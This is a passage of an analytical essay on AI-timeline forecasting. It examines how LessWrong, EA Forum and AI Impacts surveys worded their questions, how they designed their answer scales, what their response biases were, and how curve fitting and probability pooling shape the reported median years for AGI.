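### Years, clicks and curves on LessWrong

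LessWrong, an online community interested in reasoning and AI, has asked its members about the singularity since 2009. Its usual question was "By what year do you think the singularity will occur?", and members could type any answer. The median answer was 2067 in 2009, 2080 in 2011 and 2040 in 2023. In the 2023 survey, members also gave a median of 2030 for AI able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans do.

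Letting respondents type their answers caused problems that a list of permitted answers would have prevented. In 2009 one person entered the year 100,000, which pushed the mean to 9899. In 2023 the mean was 2051 with every answer included, 2071 without the years already past and 2059 without answers of 2500 or later. The median was 2040 in all three cases. When a respondent to the 2011 survey typed ".01" for a probability, the organiser couldn't tell whether that meant 1% or 0.01%.

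Early surveys also left the question itself open to two readings, which a fixed scale would not have resolved. Respondents could allow for "never" in their median, or assume that the singularity will happen. If the lognormal forecaster puts 45% on "never", the median is 2079 under the first reading and still 2040 under the second. The organiser later reworded the question to make clear that it assumed the singularity would happen.

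In 2011 some members also worried about anchoring, the tendency of answers to drift towards a number that people have just seen, because an earlier question in the survey mentioned the year 2100. The organiser moved that question after 104 responses had come in and found no significant difference between the answers before and after the move. The difference that did appear was in the opposite direction from what anchoring would cause. Respondents could type any year but favoured round ones, and the quartiles were 2050, 2080 and 2150. A printed list of round years might therefore have lost little information.

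In a 2020 LessWrong thread on AI timelines, participants used an online tool to draw a whole probability distribution. They chose their own intervals of years and gave each a probability, and the tool turned these into a curve they could post for discussion. A forecaster with a lognormal distribution might enter 37% for the years to 2036, 27% for the next ten years and 36% for everything later. The tool's range stopped at 2100, so any remaining probability covered both "after 2100" and "never".

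In November 2020 a LessWrong post called "AGI Predictions" presented a row of questions, each with a small bar running from low to high probability. Readers clicked a point on the bar to record a prediction and clicked again to remove it. Several questions asked how AGI would arrive, and none asked when. Readers gave separate probabilities that it would come from deep learning with small variations, after one to three more insights as big as deep learning, or after more than three. At most one of these could be true, so the organisers told people to keep the three answers from adding up to more than 100%. The bars didn't enforce this limit, so a reader could still give each answer 50%.

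A form can limit which numbers people enter, but they still have to check that their answers are consistent. One reader noticed that in four other questions, about economic growth and whether AGI would cause a catastrophe, the answers to three determine the fourth by probability theory. The reader's first three answers implied 47.6% for the last question, and the reader decided to enter that figure instead of an intuitive guess of 41%. Someone else replied that it would be better to revise all four answers together, since that question was last only because of the page order.

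The bars also showed who had predicted what. This helped participants find people to argue with but made their predictions less independent. One participant mentioned trying not to be swayed too much by the others "this time".

### The EA Forum's 21 positions

The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its poll of late 2025, *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, fixed the years. Respondents placed themselves on a line with 21 positions:

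2026, 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2037, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2070, 2080, 2100, 2125, 2150, 2200, 2300, later, never.

They did this three times: for AI that can do the intellectual tasks of expert humans (which the organiser treated as AGI), for the singularity, and for the world getting "crazy", which they could define themselves. The organiser suggested defining it as unemployment above 20% in most countries, or widespread political unrest. Respondents were instructed to give their median year. The group's medians were 2035 for AGI, 2038.5 for the singularity and 2035 for "crazy".

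The median of 2038.5 is the average of two neighbouring positions on the line, 2037 and 2040, because the middle of the group fell between those answers. The ".5" comes from this three-year gap in the scale and doesn't indicate precision. The AGI figure is also rounded. If people chose the nearest available year, "2035" covered everything from about mid-2033 to 2036, and the organiser estimated that a continuous scale would have given about 2034.

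This rounding hardly matters for a group median, since individual members disagree by decades. It is also coarser where the forecasts are vaguer. From 2030 onwards, each position on the scale represents a wait roughly 20% to 60% longer than the one before, so the positions are close together in the near future and far apart through the 22nd century. That suits beliefs shaped like the lognormal curve, for which the difference between 5 and 7 years matters about as much as that between 50 and 70.

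The uneven spacing may also have influenced the answers. Nine of the 21 positions are at or before 2040, and 2050 is in the middle. A respondent without a firm view may take the middle of a line to be the ordinary answer and the ends to be extreme. On a line with equal ten-year steps from 2030 to 2210, the middle would be 2120, and 2050 would look like an early guess. The organiser did not run a second version with different spacing, so nobody knows how much this affected the results. The closest comparison is LessWrong's 2023 survey, where people typed their years. Its median was five years earlier than the EA Forum's for AGI and a year and a half later for the singularity, so the EA Forum's line did not shift both answers in the same direction. But the two groups had different members and answered two years apart, which could account for gaps of that size.

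The display caused more confusion than the spacing did. One respondent chose the fourth position, which meant 2029, for "crazy", but the software showed this beside the comment as "70% 2026". It seems to have measured how far the marker was from the centre towards one end of the line. The fourth position is seven of the ten steps from the centre, at the eleventh position, to the left end, which was labelled "2026". A reader who didn't know this would naturally understand a 70% chance by 2026, when the respondent meant a 50% chance by 2029. Another participant had to ask someone to confirm what the position meant, and suggested that people write their forecasts out in words. A third had to ask which of the three events somebody's "2033" was for.

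Two of the organiser's summaries are also easy to misread. About 15% of respondents expected AGI by 2030 or sooner, meaning that their median year was 2030 or earlier. This is different from a 15% chance of AGI by 2030, since somebody with a median of 2040 may give AGI by 2030 a 10% chance, and somebody with a median of 2030 gives it only 50%. The organiser also reported how long after AGI respondents expected the world to get "crazy". The gap was about one year when comparing the group's medians, but about three years when matching each person's two answers. Both figures can be right, because the gap between two medians generally differs from the typical person's gap.

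One commenter put the chance of AGI by 2035 at far less than 1 in 10,000 but had no idea how to choose a median year. To illustrate this, the commenter used a random number generator, which gave 2158 and then 2083, and neither seemed better than the other. The poll offered only years as answers, so the commenter could not enter the probability they were sure of. A question that fixed the year and asked for a probability would have captured it.

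Wide bins of years let respondents answer vaguely, which makes the result vague too. AI Impacts lists a 2007 poll with 888 answers whose median is known only to lie between 2030 and 2050. Asking respondents for the years by which they think the chance of human-level AI will reach 10%, 50% and 90% avoids this.

### What a coarse scale loses

A scale of words works only if readers know it, and many don't. Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave IPCC sentences to members of the public in 24 countries and asked what probabilities they conveyed. Readers gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than it should have. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their interpretations closer to the official ones. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite earlier evidence that readers also interpret such words differently depending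 on how serious the consequences seem. This is a particular problem for AGI, since readers disagree so much about its consequences.

Writers don't always follow the scales either. A former analyst who had written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments said in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework, which the analyst found "restrictive and cumbersome". The analyst also used "quite unlikely" to mean less than 30% of the time, which matches none of the official bands. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* reports that critics complained of inconsistent uncertainty language in the IPCC's fifth assessment.

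Even if writers and readers all know the scale by heart, rounding a forecast to fit it loses information. To measure the effect on accuracy, Friedman and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament, rounded them into bins like those that verbal scales imply, including the bins of ICD 203, and compared them with the originals. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The loss did not come only from extreme probabilities or from questions about the very near future, and it did not depend on one particular scoring method.

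A little algebra shows where the loss comes from. A common penalty for a forecast is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event's real chance is $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right is unavoidable, because even a perfect forecaster can't know how a chance event will turn out. The second is the extra penalty for reporting the wrong probability. If 18% is reported as "very unlikely" under ICD 203, and a reader takes that to mean 12.5%, the middle of the band, the extra penalty is $0.055^2$, or about 0.003. The unavoidable part is 0.148, so rounding raises the expected penalty by only 2%. Rounding can therefore change a forecast by nearly a third and still add little to the average penalty.

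Kent abandoned eleven steps because fine percentages suggest a precision that nobody has, and this is also the main defence of coarse scales for AGI. If a forecaster can't explain why 18% is better than 15%, the extra precision is unjustified, and readers may mistake it for the output of a calculation. The tournament results show that people can make fine distinctions about elections and wars, but those questions resolved fairly soon, which gave the forecasters quick feedback that AGI forecasters lack. The results therefore don't show that anybody can make such fine distinctions about AGI.

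For poorly understood subjects, Mastrandrea and colleagues go further, telling IPCC authors to attach a likelihood only when confidence in the finding is high, and otherwise to describe how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. They also warn against using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". AGI forecasts would often fail the requirement for high confidence, and a median year invites the same confusion between even odds and ignorance. One person may say "50% by 2040" after weighing a great deal of evidence, and another because 50% feels neutral.

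These are good reasons to doubt the last digit, but weaker reasons to replace the number with a word. "Very unlikely" rests on the same evidence as "8%". A forecaster who wants to admit doubt can give a range, such as 5–12%, and the IPCC's guidance recommends a range or a full distribution instead of a word wherever there is enough information for one. An organiser who has collected percentages can also sort them into any of the three scales later, but one who has collected only words can't recover the percentages. A coarse scale also distorts changes over time. On ICD 203, a forecaster who moves from 8% to 18% stays in "very unlikely", while a move from 19% to 21% changes the category to "unlikely".

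Fixed scales do the most damage at low probabilities, where a few percentage points can multiply the risk. Take three forecasters who give AGI a 3%, 8% and 18% chance of arriving by 2030. Suppose a government could take a precaution now that would avert $100 billion of losses if AGI arrived by then and would be useless otherwise. Counting only the expected money saved, the government should pay at most $100 billion times the probability that AGI arrives by 2030.

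| Chance by 2030 | Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC (narrowest term) | Precaution worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Almost certainly not | Almost no chance | Very unlikely | $3 billion |
| 8% | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | $8 billion |
| 18% | No term | Very unlikely | Unlikely | $18 billion |

If the precaution costs $5 billion, the government should pay for it when the chance is 8% but not when it is 3%. The IPCC's "very unlikely" covers both, so an official who hears only that term can't tell which chance was forecast. If the precaution costs $10 billion, the choice depends on whether the chance is 8% or 18%, and ICD 203 uses "very unlikely" for both.

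## Large surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2026

Many of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from conferences on AGI. In 2016 AI Impacts began surveying a larger and broader group, researchers who had recently published at the leading machine learning venues. It has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, most recently in December 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. Respondents enter their own years or percentages, which avoids the rounding of bins and word scales. The surveyors also deliberately varied the wording of their questions, and some of these changes moved the median by decades.

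### The four rounds

In the first round, AI Impacts and its collaborators wrote to 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second round as a rerun, with authors from the same two conferences. In 2023 the surveyors added three more conferences and a journal. AI Impacts reports that they emailed 20,066 addresses, 1,607 of which failed, and received 2,778 replies.

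The 2024 round used the same six venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* came out in September 2026, 21 months after the respondents answered. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations. The surveyors then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

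| Round | Invited | Answers analysed | Reply rate | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL, 50% year | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

HLMI means machines outdoing human workers at every task, and FAOL means the same for every occupation. Each date in the table is the year when a curve combining many respondents' answers reaches 50%. The FAOL date for the 2016 survey comes from *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), which gives that survey's median waits as 45 years for HLMI and 120 years for FAOL.

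Other publications give slightly different dates for the same rounds. The table gives 2059 as the 2022 median for HLMI, as in the latest results, but Grace and colleagues described their 2023 median of 2047 as 13 years earlier than the 2022 median, which would put the 2022 median at 2060. The 2016 median appears as both 2061 and 2062. Rounding, or small changes in how analysts fit and average the curves, could easily produce these differences. A difference of a year or two between reports therefore doesn't show that researchers changed their minds.

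### Asking for years or for probabilities

The surveyors randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms of question. One group gave years for fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that respondents kept the same form throughout to reduce confusion. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had similar beliefs on average, so a large difference between their answers would have to come from the form of the question.

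In 2023 the difference was large for FAOL. The median answer was a 50% chance of arrival within 70 years in the fixed-probabilities group, and a 10% chance within 50 years in the fixed-years group. A single cumulative curve through both points would have to stay at or below 10% for 50 years and then climb to 50% in the next 20, which few people have a reason to expect.

The lognormal curve from earlier, with a sigma of 1, gives a sense of the size of the disagreement. If such a curve reaches 50% after 70 years, it is already at 37% after 50 years, which is nearly four times the other group's answer. If it is only at 10% after 50 years, it doesn't reach 50% until

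$$50\,e^{1.28} \approx 180 \text{ years}$$

have passed. Counting from 2023, the two groups' median years would be 2093 and 2203. The published median of 2116 combines both groups' answers and lies between these years. If AI Impacts had used only the fixed-probabilities form, it would probably have reported a date about two decades earlier.

The surveys don't establish why the two question forms give such different answers. One plausible reason is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 50% seems to imply that it will eventually get that high, so a doubtful respondent may just name a distant year. A respondent asked for the chance within 50 years can express the same doubt by answering 5%.

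The older surveys by Müller and Bostrom, by Kruel and at Winter Intelligence all gave respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years. If AI Impacts' result applies to those respondents too, the surveys would have found later dates by naming the years and asking for probabilities. Neither form is clearly the better guide to what respondents really think, and many of them may not have had a definite probability in mind until someone asked.

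### Asking about tasks or occupations

The second experiment varied the event respondents were asked to predict. Some got the question about tasks (HLMI) and others the one about occupations (FAOL). In the 2024 round, the median answer was 56 years later for occupations than for tasks.

Logic seems to require almost the opposite. A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks such as examining patients, planning operations and carrying them out. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of a surgeon's tasks, and the same goes for every other occupation. HLMI would then bring FAOL with it. In every future where HLMI has arrived by year $t$, FAOL has arrived too, so

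$$P(\text{FAOL by } t) \ge P(\text{HLMI by } t).$$

The median year for FAOL should therefore be no later than the one for HLMI. It could be earlier if some difficult task belongs to no occupation, since machines would need to master that task for HLMI but not for FAOL. *Forecasting Transformative AI* treats the wording of the two questions as logically equivalent.

Grace and colleagues are more careful, because people may disagree about how tasks relate to occupations. Doing a job may require more than doing each of its tasks separately. A hospital doctor, for instance, has to notice which task needs doing next and take responsibility for the patient overall. Read literally, "every task" includes this noticing and coordinating, but respondents may not have read the question that way.

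In 2023 the combined forecasts gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, a gap of only ten years. At the 50% mark the gap was 69 years. The researchers who got the occupations question thus gave early automation some chance, but put far more weight than the other group on a very long wait.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. The FAOL group could allow for wars, bans and collapses, which would make its forecast later.

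To explain the whole gap, however, the chance of disruption would have to be very high. Suppose that, without disruption, the wait for either event follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 18 years, the 2024 result for HLMI, and a sigma of 1. The chance of arrival by 2098, 74 years after the survey, is then 92%. The FAOL group gave only 50% by that year. For disruption alone to account for the difference, the chance that no disruption prevents FAOL would have to be

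$$\frac{0.50}{0.92} \approx 0.54.$$

Researchers would have to believe there is a 46% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent full automation this century. Some may well believe this, but it seems too pessimistic to be the typical view behind the result.

The order of the questions is another possible explanation for the gap. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could take over several occupations, including AI researcher, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. FAOL can't arrive until every occupation is automatable, so these questions drew attention to the occupations that would delay it. The HLMI group wasn't prompted to look for the hardest task. "Every task" is just as demanding as "every occupation", but respondents could easily read it and think of typical tasks.

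Grace and colleagues test their questions by having people talk aloud about how they understand the survey while taking it. From these sessions, they suspect that some respondents include physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. Others may estimate when employers will actually replace their workers, even though the question asks only when machines could do the work. Either reading would make the FAOL forecasts later. It would also mean that the two groups were forecasting different events, so their answers need not contradict each other.

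These explanations could all be partly right. Portfolio reports that, even after the 2024 round, the surveyors find it unclear why the gap is so large, and say that the different definitions and wording may account for some of it. They could test the explanations separately, for example by giving half of the FAOL group the assumption about disruption, or by asking about FAOL before any particular occupation. Until someone does so, quoting only the HLMI date leaves out half of the evidence. It is equally fair to summarize the 2024 round by saying that AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at every task by 2042 or that they don't expect machines to be able to do every job until 2098.

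### Who answered, and who did not

About 90% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't reply. People with strong opinions about AI's future may be more willing to spend time on a survey about it, so the views of those who replied may differ from the views of those who didn't.

In the *FAQ*, which appeared before the 2024 results and mostly discusses the 2023 round, Grace replies that the response rate was normal for a survey of this kind. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but rates fell as the invitation list grew, and it predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another large survey of AI researchers, with similar recruiting methods, had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons are evidence against the charge that AI Impacts recruited poorly, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a skewed sample.

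Uneven response rates could make a survey's median forecast too early. For example, if researchers who expect HLMI before 2042 were twice as likely to reply as those who expect it later, and they sent half of the replies, they would make up only a third of the people invited. The median for everyone invited would then be later than 2042, perhaps by many years.

Grace gives several reasons to doubt a strong bias of this kind. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The surveyors paid respondents, typically $50, and sent many reminders, which should have brought in people with little interest in the subject. In 2022 Grace also tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, some of which linked the survey to organisations concerned about AI's dangers, and found no systematic difference in response rates. Of those who answered at least one question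 in 2023, 95% finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

The surveyors also looked up public information about many of the people who had not replied. Women were only about 66% as likely to reply as the average invited person, but they made up around a tenth of the group, so this could have affected the results only slightly. People who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely to reply, and those who replied expected HLMI earlier than others did. Correcting for their lower response rate would therefore make the median earlier. Neither difference is as large as the twofold one in the calculation above. But the surveyors could compare only traits such as gender and education, because they could not look up when non-respondents expected HLMI.

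The 2024 invitation included a link where people who declined could explain why, but only twelve of the thousands who declined used it. Two of the twelve said that one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. If the same proportion held among everyone who declined, it would be large enough to matter, but twelve answers are far too few to tell.

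Much of the *FAQ* defends the surveys' results about the risk of human extinction, which have drawn the most criticism. Its strongest argument is that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, so people deeply worried about AI can't have produced the result by replying in large numbers. Grace doesn't make the same comparison for the dates, so this argument doesn't rule out a similar bias in them. There is weak evidence against such a bias, because only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them gave early dates, they could not have moved the median very far by themselves.

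Even a perfect response rate would leave out some of the best-informed people. AI Impacts finds its respondents through their publications, and the companies that build the most capable models have been publishing less at the six venues. According to Portfolio, the surveyors think researchers at these companies are probably under-represented. The effect on the median is hard to judge. These researchers see new systems before anyone else does, and the heads of several such companies have given much earlier dates than 2042. But the researchers also have careers and shares that depend on rapid progress. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that surveys of AI researchers in general may over-represent people who are optimistic about what AI can do.

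Publishing papers on machine learning does not make someone good at forecasting it. Grace concedes that respondents disagree so widely that their individual forecasts must be fairly inaccurate on average, though the group's combined judgment might be better. She recommends treating the results as rough estimates, but thinks they are still worth having because governments deciding how to regulate AI already rely on guesses about its future.

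### What the fall from 2061 to 2042 can show

Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the median year for HLMI moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. The median wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, but eight of those years are simply the time that passed between the surveys.

AI Impacts surveyed a new set of authors each time, so the median could have moved by 19 years without any researcher changing their mind. Suppose that 60% of the authors in one round expect HLMI in 2065 and 40% expect it in 2040, which makes the median 2065. If enough newcomers who expect 2040 then enter the field to reverse these proportions, the median drops to 2040, even though every author from the first round still gives the same date. Machine learning grew very quickly in these years, so many of the authors invited in 2024 would not have been publishing in 2016.

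Separating the two effects requires surveying the same people twice. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers who had presented work at NeurIPS or ICML, some of whom had also answered AI Impacts' questions in 2016. Among those who took part both times, the median forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57. However, the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

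The 2019 respondents also expected many narrower milestones earlier than researchers had in 2016. This can be consistent with their later date for HLMI, since someone can be impressed by progress on particular tasks and still come to think that the last ones will take longer. AI Impacts points out that Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, which makes their results difficult to compare with AI Impacts' surveys. Even so, the 2019 result suggests caution in reading the similar medians of 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022 as stable opinion, because individual researchers may have changed their forecasts substantially in both directions during those six years.

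Most of the fall came after 2022. The median dropped by 12 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two rounds. The surveyors also added four venues in 2023, so new kinds of respondents could have contributed to the drop. The new venues can't explain the further drop of five years in 2024, when the surveyors used the same venues again, but the lower response rate might have changed the mix of people who replied.

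The FAOL date also fell, from 2164 in 2022 to 2098 in 2024, which strengthens the case that opinion really changed. AI Impacts kept its wording almost the same, so any bias from the wording should affect every round in a similar way and distort the dates themselves much more than the differences between rounds.

The surveys are therefore good evidence that researchers who publish at these venues expected human-level AI sooner in 2024 than their counterparts did in 2022, but much weaker evidence for any particular date. In the latest round, changing the question from tasks to occupations moved the median by 56 years, almost three times as much as eight years of progress in AI did. Agreement among thousands of respondents doesn't make the date much more reliable, because they had all seen the same new systems and could all have overestimated or underestimated their significance.

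The median of 2042 was also nearly two years old when AI Impacts published it. Anyone who quotes it as the current view of AI researchers assumes that their opinions barely changed between December 2024 and September 2026, but the median moved by 12 years in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

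## How many answers become one curve

AI Impacts put the 2023 survey's median year for HLMI at 2047. Half of the respondents had given probabilities for fixed numbers of years instead of naming a year for 50%, so the analysts could not sort everyone's answers and pick the middle one. They drew a cumulative curve for each respondent and averaged the curves. Adamczewski repeated both steps with other methods to see how much the published dates depend on the choice of method.

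### Fitting a curve to three answers

A full curve gives a probability for any calendar year, so we can use it to compare answers to different questions. The HLMI question covered the chances within 10, 20 and 40 years, while the FAOL question covered 10, 20 and 50. Grace and colleagues attribute this mismatch to a mistake in an earlier survey. "Within 20 years" also meant by 2036 in the 2016 survey and by 2043 in the 2023 survey.

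The analysts first corrected or removed some answers. When people typed "2033" where the question asked for a number of years, the analysts took them to mean 10. They deleted answers in which the probability fell as time went on, a mistake that 196 people made. They also replaced "never" and "infinity" with 100,000,000 years. Small changes to the code and the data cleaning explain why the 2022 median for HLMI appears as both 2059 and 2060.

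The analysts then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. Like the lognormal, it has a long right tail. Its density at $t$ years is

$$f(t) = \frac{t^{\,k-1}\,e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}},$$

where $\theta$ stretches the curve along the time axis, $k$ sets its shape, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. With $k = 1$ this is the exponential distribution. A larger $k$ makes very early arrival less likely.

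Any two answers fix $k$ and $\theta$, so the curve can't be adjusted to fit the third. In 2023, among people who were asked for years, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. The gamma curve through the 10% and 50% answers has a $k$ of about 1.5 and reaches 90% after a little over 52 years, so it would be a good fit for someone who gave those three answers. But suppose another person thinks HLMI will come either fairly soon or after a very long time, and answers 10, 20 and 150 years. The gamma curve through their first two answers reaches 90% after only 35 years and is practically at 100% by year 150.

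When no curve fits, the analysts need a rule for choosing the least bad one. AI Impacts minimised the squared error,

$$L_{\text{sq}} = \sum_i (p_i - \hat p_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the respondent's probability and $\hat p_i$ is the curve's probability at the same point. For the person who answered 10, 20 and 150 years, the curve that ignores the 90% answer misses it by ten percentage points and has a penalty of $0.1^2 = 0.01$. A gamma curve through the 50% and 90% answers would give a 38% chance of arrival within 10 years, where the person said 10%, and its penalty would be about 0.08. The squared error thus favours ignoring the 90% answer. No curve can overshoot 90% by more than ten points or fall short of 10% by more than ten, so ignoring either answer in this way is always cheap.

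Adamczewski found that in some of the worst fits, the curve passed exactly through two of a respondent's three answers and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave more than 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 7,000.

Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead:

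$$L_{\log} = -\sum_i \left[\,p_i \ln \hat p_i + (1-p_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\,\right].$$

As the curve approaches 100% where the respondent said 90%, $\ln(1-\hat p_i)$ falls toward negative infinity and the penalty grows without limit. A change from 90% to 99.98% adds about as much squared error as a change from 50% to 60%, but about 27 times as much log loss.

Whatever the penalty, a gamma curve can't fit every set of three answers exactly. Adamczewski therefore also used more flexible curves of his own design, which are smooth and match all three answers exactly. The mathematics behind them is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves. He argues that analysts should override people's answers only if they have a strong theoretical reason to expect a particular shape, and the earlier analyses gave none for the gamma.

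The objection is sound. Adamczewski judged that the squared error fit more than 15% of the data extremely poorly. But using the log loss or the flexible curves didn't change the combined curve much, and he doesn't fully understand why. Part of the reason is probably the same ten-point limit that kept the penalty for bad fits small. If 15% of the curves are ten points too high in a given year, they raise the average by only 1.5 points. The fit therefore matters much more to anyone studying individual respondents than to someone who wants the survey's median year.

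### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

How people's answers are combined matters far more. Suppose one person is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain it will arrive in 2060. Each person's cumulative curve jumps from 0 to 100% in a single step.

Grace and colleagues average the probabilities at each year. If $F_i(t)$ is person $i$'s probability of arrival by year $t$, the pooled curve for $n$ people is

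$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t).$$

For the two people in the example, it jumps to 50% in 2030, stays there for thirty years and jumps to 100% in 2060. The other option is to average the years at each probability:

$$\bar F^{-1}(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i^{-1}(p),$$

where $F_i^{-1}(p)$ is the year in which person $i$'s curve reaches $p$. The 10%, 50% and 90% years are now all 2045, so the pooled forecast is certain of a date that both people consider impossible.

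The mean arrival year is 2045 by either method, and the two averages always share the same mean. They differ in how widely they spread the probability around it. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give the variance when one averages probabilities, which with equal weights is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2.$$

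This is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. The two people in the example are each certain of their year, so the whole variance of $15^2$ comes from their disagreement, which averaging the years removes.

Real forecasters are less certain, but the two ways of averaging still give different results. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows this with two bell curves centred on 1 and 3. Averaging their probabilities gives a curve with two peaks, while averaging their quantiles gives a single bell curve. In a timeline forecast, the quantiles would be years.

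Howerton and colleagues argue that the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles should depend on why people disagree. They simulated epidemics with four models, two assuming that immunity wears off and two that it lasts. For the total number of cases, averaging probabilities preserved the outcomes expected under each assumption. Averaging quantiles created a peak in probability between them, at a number of cases that neither assumption made likely, and did worse in 84% of the simulated outcomes. For the height of the epidemic's peak, the models differed mainly in their estimates of how fast the disease spreads. When the true rate was the average of those estimates, averaging quantiles did better 71% of the time.

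Disagreement about AGI seems to come partly from rival theories and partly from noise. If one person thinks current methods will suffice and another thinks they will fail, a date halfway between their forecasts may fit neither theory. But people who share a theory can still write 20 years or 30 more or less at random, and it makes sense to average that noise away. We can't tell from the survey's three numbers which kind of disagreement lies behind them.

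Experience with other forecasts doesn't settle how best to combine them either. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports evidence that averaging quantiles does better when the individual forecasts have large biases. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed best method. Simple averages of probabilities tend to be too uncertain in short-range disease forecasts, but for longer-range COVID-19 predictions, where individual models were overconfident, a version that left out the extreme values did best. Epidemiologists can check their methods against outcomes within weeks or months, which nobody can do for AGI.

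A simple average of years is unusable for AI Impacts' data, because a few huge answers overwhelm it. The median wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years in 2023, but the mean was about 784,000 years. A single "never", entered as 100,000,000 years, adds 100,000 years to the average of a thousand people. When analysts average probabilities instead, that respondent contributes a chance close to zero in every year of interest. Grace and colleagues found that their results did not depend on the exact number they substituted for "never".

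### Small probabilities and the median

Averaging probabilities has its own weakness, because differences between small probabilities hardly affect the mean. If two people give AGI a 1% and a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, the arithmetic mean is 5.5%. If the more doubtful person lowers their estimate tenfold, to 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%.

The geometric mean of odds responds more strongly. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. To pool forecasts for a given year, one multiplies everyone's odds, takes the $n$th root, and turns the result back into a probability:

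$$o(t) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad \bar F(t) = \frac{o(t)}{1+o(t)}.$$

For 1% and 10%, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, so

$$o = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{99}\times\tfrac{1}{9}} \approx 0.0335,$$

which is a probability of 3.2%. Replacing the 1% with 0.1% gives 1.0%. This method averages the logarithms of the odds, and its other name is logarithmic pooling. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to anyone who wants to take experts seriously when they assign low probabilities.

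Whether the geometric mean is a wise choice depends on why people give very small probabilities. If someone has studied the question and arrived at 0.1%, the arithmetic mean loses useful information. But someone else may type 0.1% just to express strong doubt, and then the geometric mean gives a casual choice of digits a lot of influence.

The survey data are even harder to combine because, for almost any year, many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to those values, and many respondents gave exactly 0% or 100% themselves. A single 0% makes the geometric mean of the odds zero, however many people disagree. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, as the believers in 2030 and 2060 do for 2040, the geometric mean is undefined.

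Analysts can avoid this problem by capping the extremes, for example by counting anything below 1% as 1% and anything above 99% as 99%. But the result then depends heavily on where they set the caps, so Adamczewski rejected the method for a headline figure. He did use it to judge the arithmetic mean of probabilities, which on these data gives roughly the same curve as the geometric mean of odds with caps at about 10% and 90%. Using Grace and colleagues' method is thus roughly equivalent to distrusting every probability outside that range, which is odd in a survey that asks half its respondents for their 10% and 90% years.

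Adamczewski settled on the median. At each year one lines up everyone's probabilities and takes the middle one:

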